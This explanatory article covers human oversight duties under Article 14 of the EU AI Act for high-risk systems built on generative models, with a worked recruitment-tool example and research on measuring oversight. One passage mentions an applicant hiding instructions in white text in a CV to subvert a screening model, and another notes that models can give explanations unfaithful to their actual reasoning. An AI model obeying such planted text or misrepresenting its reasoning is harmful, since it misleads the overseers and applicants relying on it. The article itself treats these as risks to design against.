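# Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems and why generative models make them hard to meet

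## What is a high-risk AI system, and when does a generative model become part of one?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, roughly those whose mistakes can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty, or harm their health. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it, before selling it, so that people can effectively monitor it and step in. This is hard to do for generative models, which produce text, images, code or other content, because nobody can list in advance everything they will produce. But the requirement applies to a generative product only if the product counts as high-risk, and many do not.

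### Two routes into the high-risk category

The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next; they are legal but subject to strict requirements. The third level carries transparency duties. For example, providers of generative systems must mark their output as artificial. The fourth level covers everything else, which is most AI software, and the Act leaves it largely unregulated.

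Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first is based on product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case.

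The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route to high-risk status. An AI component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Software that only assists the user or improves performance does not qualify simply because it is part of a regulated product. Under the same law, the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and machinery law is to include equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

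The other route, Annex III, matters more for language models. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves a use that the annex names, such as evaluating job candidates or establishing a person's credit score.

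The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed reading of the annex so far. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the category if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) gives four conditions, and meeting one of them is enough. The provider must intend the system to:

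- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the matter; or
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or economic situation.

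The European Commission reads the conditions for exemption narrowly. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines does preparatory work, but one that recommends an outcome in the case does not. Sorting files by document type is procedural, while labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement and falls outside the exemption. Summarising an applicant's file, an obvious job for a language model, is probably closer to labelling than to sorting, because it involves choosing what to leave out.

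Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Those that claim it must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule them and impose penalties if they misclassified a system to avoid the rules. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

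### Providers, deployers, models and systems

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation, such as an employer or a hospital, that uses the system under its own authority. The provider is responsible for the design duties, while the deployer manages the risks of actual use. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, lists "assigning competent human oversight" among the deployer's tasks.

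A deployer can become a provider without building much. Under Article 25, it takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that buys a general chatbot and sets it up to rank applicants may therefore become a provider and take on a provider's design duties.

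The distinction between a model and a system matters just as much, because high-risk status and the oversight requirement that comes with it apply to the system. A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Before a recruiter can make much use of one, someone has to add an interface, instructions and perhaps a connection to the applicant database. The result is an AI system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, summarises the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The company that trained the model may also be the provider of the system, or may have had no part in it.

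### How a generative model is trained and produces output

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of raw text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This is called self-supervised training because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label them. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers tune it further, often with human feedback. People compare alternative answers, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and they then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Many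 developers also reward correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

To write a reply, the model calculates probabilities for the next token, and software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling. If the model gives "relevant" a probability of 60%, "extensive" 30% and "limited" 10% after the words "The applicant's experience is", roughly one run in ten will continue with "limited", and the rest of the text will build on that word. The same CV can therefore lead to different summaries on different days. A provider can reduce this variation by setting the software to always pick the most probable token, but the output still depends on the exact wording of the input. Many image generators work differently, starting from random noise and removing it step by step, but their output also depends on chance.

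These models are also nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the others. An extra line in a CV may change nothing for one applicant and reverse the decision on another. In a linear system, each input has a fixed effect. A simple credit score, for example, might add five points for every year in the same job, whoever the customer is. Generative models are neural networks, which apply a simple nonlinear function between their layers of multiplication and addition, such as turning every negative number into zero. Without these functions, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula, which would be too crude to model language.

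### Products built on a language model

Three hypothetical products run on the same language model. The first reads applications for a vacancy, scores them and gives the recruiter a top five. This product is high-risk because Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates. The exemption doesn't apply, because a ranking goes well beyond preparatory work, and a tool that predicts from personal data how well someone will do a job is profiling that person. The recruiter makes the final choice, but the European Commission considers it enough that the system "appreciably influences the decision-making process".

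The second product drafts marketing copy. Annex III does not list that use, so the product is not high-risk even if the copy is poor or misleading, though other laws and the duty to mark generated content may apply. The same is true if the copy presents the company as a good place to work, as long as it does not concern a particular vacancy. Annex III does list targeted job advertising, so it covers a system that decides who sees a particular job advertisement.

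The third system writes job descriptions, and whether it is high-risk depends on how it is used. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the system only turns them into prose, the draft guidelines treat this as a narrow procedural task and exempt it. If the system works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, it is high-risk, because those qualifications help determine who gets the job. With a language model, changing a single sentence in the prompt may be enough to switch from one use to the other.

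The classification in these examples depends on the intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This definition works well enough for a product with one job, but a general assistant can do all three jobs and thousands more, and its provider may prefer to name none of them. According to the European Commission, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it.

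The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers of general-purpose AI expressly mention recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing. If the passage survives into the final guidelines, many general assistants will come under the oversight requirement, and their providers will have to design oversight for uses they never described in detail. A provider could object that the Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and that the Commission is using foreseeability to extend intended purpose to some of that misuse. The objection has some merit, but it is weaker when a provider advertises its assistant to personnel departments, because regulators can reasonably treat an advertised use as an intended one.

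Splitting a product into parts does not avoid classification either. When several AI systems jointly influence a decision about an individual, the guidelines treat them as one system. The guidelines extend this to AI agents, in which a model uses software tools to take a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. A module that only reformats CVs loses its exemption once it is part of a chain that ends in a ranking of candidates.

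### A human reviewer does not change the classification

According to the European Commission, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use falls under Annex III, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose. A system that only advises a person can therefore fall under Annex III just as one that decides alone can. Human involvement can matter for the exemption, but only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement of finished work.

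The hiring examples are stricter still. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters keep full discretion to override it. So is a background-check tool whose risk scores move some candidates down the list before anyone reads their files, even though the process formally includes human review. Under the rules on managing workers, a system counts as making a decision if the manager relies significantly on its output, even when the manager formally makes the decision.

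It follows from these positions that a reviewer who cannot overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk category, since even a recruiter who can reject every recommendation does not. Such a reviewer also could not satisfy the exemption for detecting decision patterns, because the "proper" review it requires has to be meaningful and comprehensive. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk, and a provider cannot use that oversight to argue that the system is not high-risk.

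### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I, but the Digital Omnibus postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June. (The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with these dates.) The law is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

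The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and other guidance, and to member states that had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. In their view, keeping the original date risked raising compliance costs more than could be justified. The classification guidelines were also late. Joe Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, written for a privacy professionals' association, gives February 2026 as the original deadline, and the draft came out on 19 May. The Commission first invited comments until 23 June, then extended the period to 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the treatment of general-purpose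 systems could still change.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply get a further reprieve. Their providers can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The reprieve may be worth little to providers of generative products, because many of these products get a new underlying model every few months, and it would be hard to argue that replacing the model leaves the design unchanged.

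## What must a provider design and document before the system is sold?

Article 14 sets out the oversight duty in five paragraphs. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty but did not change its wording; the European Commission's *Article 14*, an entry in its online AI Act Explorer, shows no amendments in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Most of the article describes what a person must be able to do while the system is running, but the provider must meet the obligation before the first sale, usually without knowing who that person will be.

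### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", meaning the screens, alerts and controls that an overseer uses. Much of the difficulty of meeting this requirement with generative models comes from the word "effectively", which the Act does not define.

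Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). An easily foreseen case would be a recruiter who ignores the instructions and rejects everyone below a certain score without opening a file. Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data and design.

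Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a hiring system, the provider could build in a control that holds back every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, or specify that the employer should have someone reread a sample of the rejected applications every week. The provider must identify either kind of measure before the sale, even if the employer will carry it out.

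Paragraph 4 turns the general duty into five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
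- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available tools and methods of interpretation;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An engineer can build a stop button or an override and demonstrate that it works. But the provider can influence the overseer's understanding, awareness and correct interpretation only through the interface, the instructions and training material. The legal text partly allows for this, because the provider has to "enable" the overseer but does not have to guarantee success. An overseer who has the means and neglects to use them is mainly the deployer's problem. But if nearly every overseer fails at the task, it is hard to argue that the provider enabled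 them.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person. It also keeps the burden modest, since the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry for each verification can be enough.

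The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most likely users of the technology, so this exception could cover much of its use, depending on what national legislatures decide. Article 26 would still separately bar police from taking a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event rather than in real time.

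No other part of Article 14 specifies how many people must check an output or how they should check it, so the provider of a system that ranks job applicants has to work that out.

### Constraints the system cannot override

Recital 73 also states that, where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. Article 14 does not include this. Recitals help courts interpret the law but create no obligations of their own, so a provider could leave out such constraints and still argue that it complies with Article 14, though it would need to explain what it relied on instead.

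An instruction such as "never reject an applicant" is just more text in a language model's input, and the model may fail to follow it, especially if an applicant has hidden a contrary instruction in white text on a white page. Restricting the model's permissions in the surrounding software is more dependable. If the model has no access to the function that sends rejection letters, nothing in a CV can make it send one. The important limits therefore belong in the software around the model, with the written instructions as an additional help.

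The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". This is harder to meet, because the provider can build such a mechanism only if it has some idea of what a case that needs intervention looks like.

### How much room the qualifiers leave

The condition "when technically feasible" applies only to building measures into the system, and paragraph 1 has no such condition. On a literal reading, a provider that cannot feasibly build in a measure must find one that the deployer can carry out, and if that does not make oversight effective, the provider may not sell the system for that use.

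A more lenient reading is possible. Article 8, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to meet the requirements while taking into account the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider could argue that effective oversight therefore means the best oversight anyone currently knows how to provide. The literal reading seems stronger, since a clause on how to comply is an unlikely place for an exception, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

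The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities. It probably lets a provider give a simple tool a simple control. For example, if a program writes one report each time somebody asks for it, closing the window may be an adequate way to stop it. It is less clear whether a provider could omit an ability altogether, and doing so would be hard to defend in a system that affects who gets a job. The duty to enable correct interpretation is also qualified by a reference to available tools, so the provider has to do less if good tools do not exist.

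The European Commission may narrow these questions in later guidelines. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, and it intends to publish others on the requirements themselves. The oversight requirement could also be reduced for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council instructed the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product safety law already gives equal or better protection, so that specific requirements, potentially including Article 14, can be limited. These limits would not apply to hiring tools, which fall under Annex III.

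### Risk management, logs and documents

Article 9 sets an order of measures for managing risk, and oversight comes late in it. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and it gives deployers information and possibly training. Suppose a provider's model invents a qualification in one summary out of fifty. The provider must try to lower that rate, for instance with ordinary software that searches the application for every qualification in the summary, rather than only warn recruiters about the problem. Recruiters deal with the errors that remain, and the provider needs grounds for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

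Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. The tests must ensure that the system complies with every requirement in that section of the Act, including human oversight. Read strictly, this obliges the provider to set its own standard for adequate oversight, since the Act gives no figure, and then to measure whether oversight meets it. The standard could be, for example, the share of faulty summaries that recruiters should notice.

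Article 12 also requires the system to automatically log, throughout its lifetime, events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. That may go too far as a reading of the law, since Article 12 expressly requires a record of the people involved only for remote biometric identification. It is still sound practical advice, because a log entry showing that a recruiter accepted a shortlist looks the same whether the recruiter spent an hour reading it carefully or just clicked once.

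The provider records all this in two sets of documents with different readers. The instructions for use are for the deployer, and Article 13 requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must give the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output. The provider has to describe any features that help explain the output only "where applicable", and performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

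Regulators and outside assessors read the technical documentation. Annex IV requires it to contain an assessment of the oversight measures needed, a description of foreseeable unintended outcomes, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Small and medium-sized companies may submit a simplified version, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger firms. The oversight assessment is probably the most revealing part, because the provider must state in writing what people will need to do, and a regulator can later compare that with what they actually do.

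### What the law leaves to the deployer

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the instructions for use but remain free to organise their own staff and resources. The Omnibus softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, so companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge among their staff, but it did not soften the requirement that overseers be competent.

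An employer will need evidence that it has met this requirement. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart does not show that anyone has the training to question a shortlist or the authority to reject it.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator. An employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and must tell applicants that such a system is helping to decide about them.

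Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions, and private companies that provide public services, such as education, healthcare, social services and housing (Recital 96). A town council that buys a shortlisting tool must therefore do the assessment, but a furniture manufacturer using the same tool need not. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use", so its quality depends heavily on what the provider wrote.

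### Concrete measures from the Spanish AI agency

Spain's AI supervisory agency has a legally non-binding guideline on human oversight that tries to translate Article 14 into things companies can build (AESIA, 2025). The agency developed the guideline in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and authorities try out the rules together. AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025 and planned another revision after the Omnibus.

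AESIA distinguishes having a human in the loop, where a person validates each action before it takes effect, from having a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action afterwards. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when the volume is high, and discourages relying on a human on the loop because harm to someone's rights may be difficult to undo. With either method, AESIA recommends that the system allow immediate deactivation and record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. Recording both goes further than the express wording of Article 12 and would fill part of the gap in ordinary logs.

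Under the guideline, the deployer chooses between these methods, and the provider should supply the technical means for either. This is in tension with Article 14, which requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before the sale. A provider that considers its system safe only with case-by-case approval should say so in the instructions, which the deployer must follow.

AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one of its examples, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it for testing and training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in live operation could cause harm.

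### A worked example: shortlisting job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a recruitment tool that runs on a language model. An employer uploads a job description and 400 applications. The tool writes a half-page summary of each application and recommends twelve people for interview. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiters are the overseers. The features below are a reasonable way of meeting Article 14 for this product, though the article does not spell out any of them.

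To understand the tool's limits, a recruiter needs to know how it performs on applications like the ones they are reviewing. Before the sale, the provider should measure how often summaries omit or misstate something relevant, and whether this happens more with long CVs, scanned documents, certain languages or unusual careers. It should include the results in the instructions. The interface should flag files that the tool could not read properly and let the employer track its recommendations over time. For a system that awards social aid, AESIA suggests showing officials whether families with similar characteristics receive similar predictions, and a provider could do the same for similar job applicants. The employer has to train its recruiters and check that its applicants resemble those in the provider's tests. It should also assign someone to review recommendations across many vacancies,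 because bias against older applicants, for example, will rarely be visible in a single file.

A provider should do more about automation bias than put a warning on the screen, although it might argue that a warning is enough because the law requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency. The interface could show the original application first and reveal the recommendation only after the recruiter has noted a view. The provider could also include a forced-error mode, in which summaries deliberately leave out a required licence or credit one applicant with another's degree. The employer would run this exercise with its own recruiters, see which errors they miss, and respond with more training or more time per file. The test works best for errors with a clear right answer, as in AESIA's example of the insulin dose. Unfair emphasis in a summary whose sentences are all true is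 much harder to plant and to score.

To help recruiters interpret the output correctly, the provider has to explain what a recommendation means. "Recommended" might mean that the application matches the stated criteria, or that the model predicts good performance in the job, and a recruiter who confuses the two will misuse the tool. Each statement in a summary should link to the passage in the application that supports it. AESIA also suggests moving from general information to the particular case, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, the applicant might have made the shortlist with two more years of experience. The provider should obtain such a statement by changing the application and running the tool again, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it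 reached its answer. The employer must give recruiters access to the full applications and make sure that they know the criteria for the post.

The power to override depends on what the recruiter can see. If the screen shows only the twelve recommended people, the recruiter can reject a weak candidate but cannot add a strong one from the other 388. The provider should therefore make every application accessible, let the recruiter add or remove anyone without extra steps, and ensure that no rejection goes out automatically. The employer must then give the recruiter the authority and time to use these controls. Human-in-the-loop review, which AESIA recommends, would require a person to decide on every application, including those the tool did not recommend. Reviewing those 388 at three minutes each would take more than nineteen hours, which may be much of the time the employer bought the tool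 to save. An employer that allows only one afternoon for the task in effect takes away the recruiter's power to override, even if the software permits it.

Stopping the tool is easy, but stopping it in a "safe state" is harder. If a recruiter halts the process after 250 applications, the remaining 150 people must not drop out of consideration. The provider should design the tool so that an interruption sends no messages, deletes nothing and returns all 400 applications to a queue for manual review. The stop control should work from outside the model, in line with Recital 73, so that it does not depend on the model obeying an instruction. The employer has to decide who may stop the tool and on what grounds. It also needs enough staff to fill the vacancy without the tool, because recruiters who have no fallback will hesitate to stop a tool they suspect is faulty. AESIA likewise pairs immediate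 deactivation with a business continuity plan.

### Oversight duties in the United States and South Korea

The United States has no general federal law that requires private providers to design AI systems for human oversight. The closest equivalent is M-25-21, a memorandum for federal agencies that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate such systems and ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability. When practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and allowed waivers. These duties fall on the government as user and reach software companies mostly through contracts. The memorandum's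 threshold is also higher than the one in the European Commission's draft guidelines, because a tool can appreciably influence a decision without being a principal basis for it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the EU model. It applies to private companies, and its definition of high-impact AI includes evaluations that significantly affect individual rights, such as hiring and loan screening. Companies that provide such AI must arrange for human management and supervision, manage risks, protect users, keep documents, and explain results as far as technically feasible. But the Act states the supervision duty in a single line and has no counterpart to the five abilities, so more depends on the government's decree and guidelines. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's requirements for hiring tools, though the government announced a grace period of at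 least a year before it would impose fines.

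## What makes oversight effective and not just nominal?

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not say how to measure it, and researchers have tried two approaches. Some list what an overseer needs to prevent harm, and a provider can work through that list while designing the product. Others assess how much harm the overseer actually prevents, which is closer to the purpose of the law but harder to know before the product is sold.

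### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim in Article 14(2), reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, meaning that the overseer can change the system or its effects in a way that matters;
- epistemic access, meaning that the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it;
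- self-control, meaning that the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out; and
- fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

An overseer has no causal power if the stop button is broken, or if the organisation ignores objections by default. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may have every control and all the data but still lack self-control if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the first three conditions and still overrule the system when it ranks applicants of colour highly.

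*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes two cases that show how organisations can undermine these conditions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically compared income records and sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many did not, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats Robodebt as a failure of intentions, but those intentions seem to have come largely from management.

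The EDPS also describes an experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. Employees also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so an employer cannot assume that the people overseeing a system will have good intentions.

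Article 14 covers causal power and knowledge reasonably well, through the abilities to override, stop, understand and interpret. Its reference to automation bias also touches on self-control. It barely addresses intentions because, as Sterz and colleagues note, the law regulates what people do, not why they do it. Providers also have little influence over motives. Deployers have more, but they can easily get it wrong. For example, a recruiter who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness may face a conflict of roles, and having to file a report after every override may deter people from making justified ones.

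Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14(4) requires overseers to understand the system's output but does not mention its input. This omission matters for a tool that summarises job applications. If the tool cannot read the second page of a scanned CV, its summary may still look normal, and the overseer can find out what is missing only by checking the CV.

On this account, the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. An employer that gives a recruiter one afternoon for 400 applications therefore has a weak moral case for blaming the recruiter when an error gets through, because whatever made the oversight ineffective also reduced the recruiter's responsibility. (Legal responsibility may be different, as Sterz and colleagues acknowledge.)

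The conditions are less helpful in deciding how effective oversight needs to be. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open what level a given use requires. They consider an overseer's knowledge sufficient if it allows the person to achieve the aims of oversight. This standard is sensible, but a training certificate or a list of interface features can't show that an overseer meets it. Someone has to check whether the overseer recognises risks in practice.

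### More than one layer of oversight

A recruiter can meet all four conditions and still not notice that a tool has begun to rank older applicants lower, because the pattern shows only across many vacancies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes oversight as the work of several people in different positions. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

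One definition of human oversight is deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not providing oversight in this sense. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

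Human oversight can have three goals, each more ambitious than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because people must identify bad outputs that the system presents as normal. In synergy, people correct the system's errors and leave its good outputs alone reliably enough that the two together outperform either alone. Article 14 does not specify which of these it requires. A handover is not enough for a recruitment tool, because a model that invents a qualification gives no sign that it has failed.

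Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. Systemic oversight looks for problems across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it, as when a developer notices that accuracy is declining and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. One person may work in more than one layer. For example, the radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the developer that the same mistake keeps occurring.

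Most of the five abilities in Article 14 are easiest to picture in the real-time layer of oversight, but detecting "anomalies" also fits the systemic layer. A provider that designs only a review screen for the recruiter has therefore probably neglected part of the task.

The framework sets three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, someone must be capable of acting, and the action must be feasible. Suppose a recruitment tool's summary wrongly states that an applicant for a nursing job has a licence. The recruiter must have access to the original application, notice that the licence is missing from it, and realise that this is a serious error and not just a different name for the same document. The recruiter then needs the authority, skill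 and willingness to correct the summary, and a practical way to do so before the invitations go out. If recruiters succeeded at each of these five steps nine times in ten, they would correct only 59% of such errors.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, applying the template showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises suggest the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm, which is the framework's standard of effectiveness.

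### Counting what the overseer catches

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The overseer looks for cues that an output may be wrong and objects once the evidence seems strong enough. The overseer's hit rate is the share of the system's errors they notice, and their false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs they mistake for errors.

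In a hypothetical example, a recruitment tool produces 10,000 summaries, and 300 of them (3%) contain an error that matters. The recruiters notice 180 of these errors, a hit rate of 60%, and miss 120. Their false alarm rate is only 5%, but across the 9,700 correct summaries it produces 485 mistaken objections. Only 180 of their 665 objections are therefore justified.

Now suppose the provider improves the model and the error rate falls to 1%. The recruiters rarely see a mistake any more, so they become less attentive and their hit rate drops to 40%. Sterz and colleagues explain that this is likely because people reasonably turn to other tasks when a system is reliable, and learn to be careless if nothing goes wrong for a while.

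| Per 10,000 outputs, with a 5% false alarm rate | 3% error rate, 60% hit rate | 1% error rate, 40% hit rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors produced | 300 | 100 |
| Errors noticed | 180 | 40 |
| Errors remaining | 120 | 60 |
| Correct outputs challenged | 485 | 495 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 27% | 7% |

Applicants are better off in the second case because half as many errors remain, but the improvement comes entirely from the model. The overseers remove 40 errors instead of 180, and more than nine in ten of their objections are wrong, so they or their managers may decide they should stop objecting. A provider that reported only the number of remaining errors could present this as successful oversight.

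The effect of a false alarm depends on what the recruiter does next. If the recruiter rereads the application and finds that the summary was right, the only loss is time, about 24 hours for 485 checks at three minutes each. If the recruiter replaces the correct summary with a wrong one, oversight adds more errors than it removes. In this worst case, oversight would reduce the number of errors only if the false alarm rate were below about 1.9% in the first example and 0.4% in the second. A simple count also gives every error the same weight, although a missed nursing licence matters far more than a wrong graduation year.

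The European Parliament seems to have had this risk in mind in 2023. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) reports that Parliament's proposed text added that people should not interfere where this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance". The final Article 14 contains no such limit, though its general aim of minimising risks arguably implies one.

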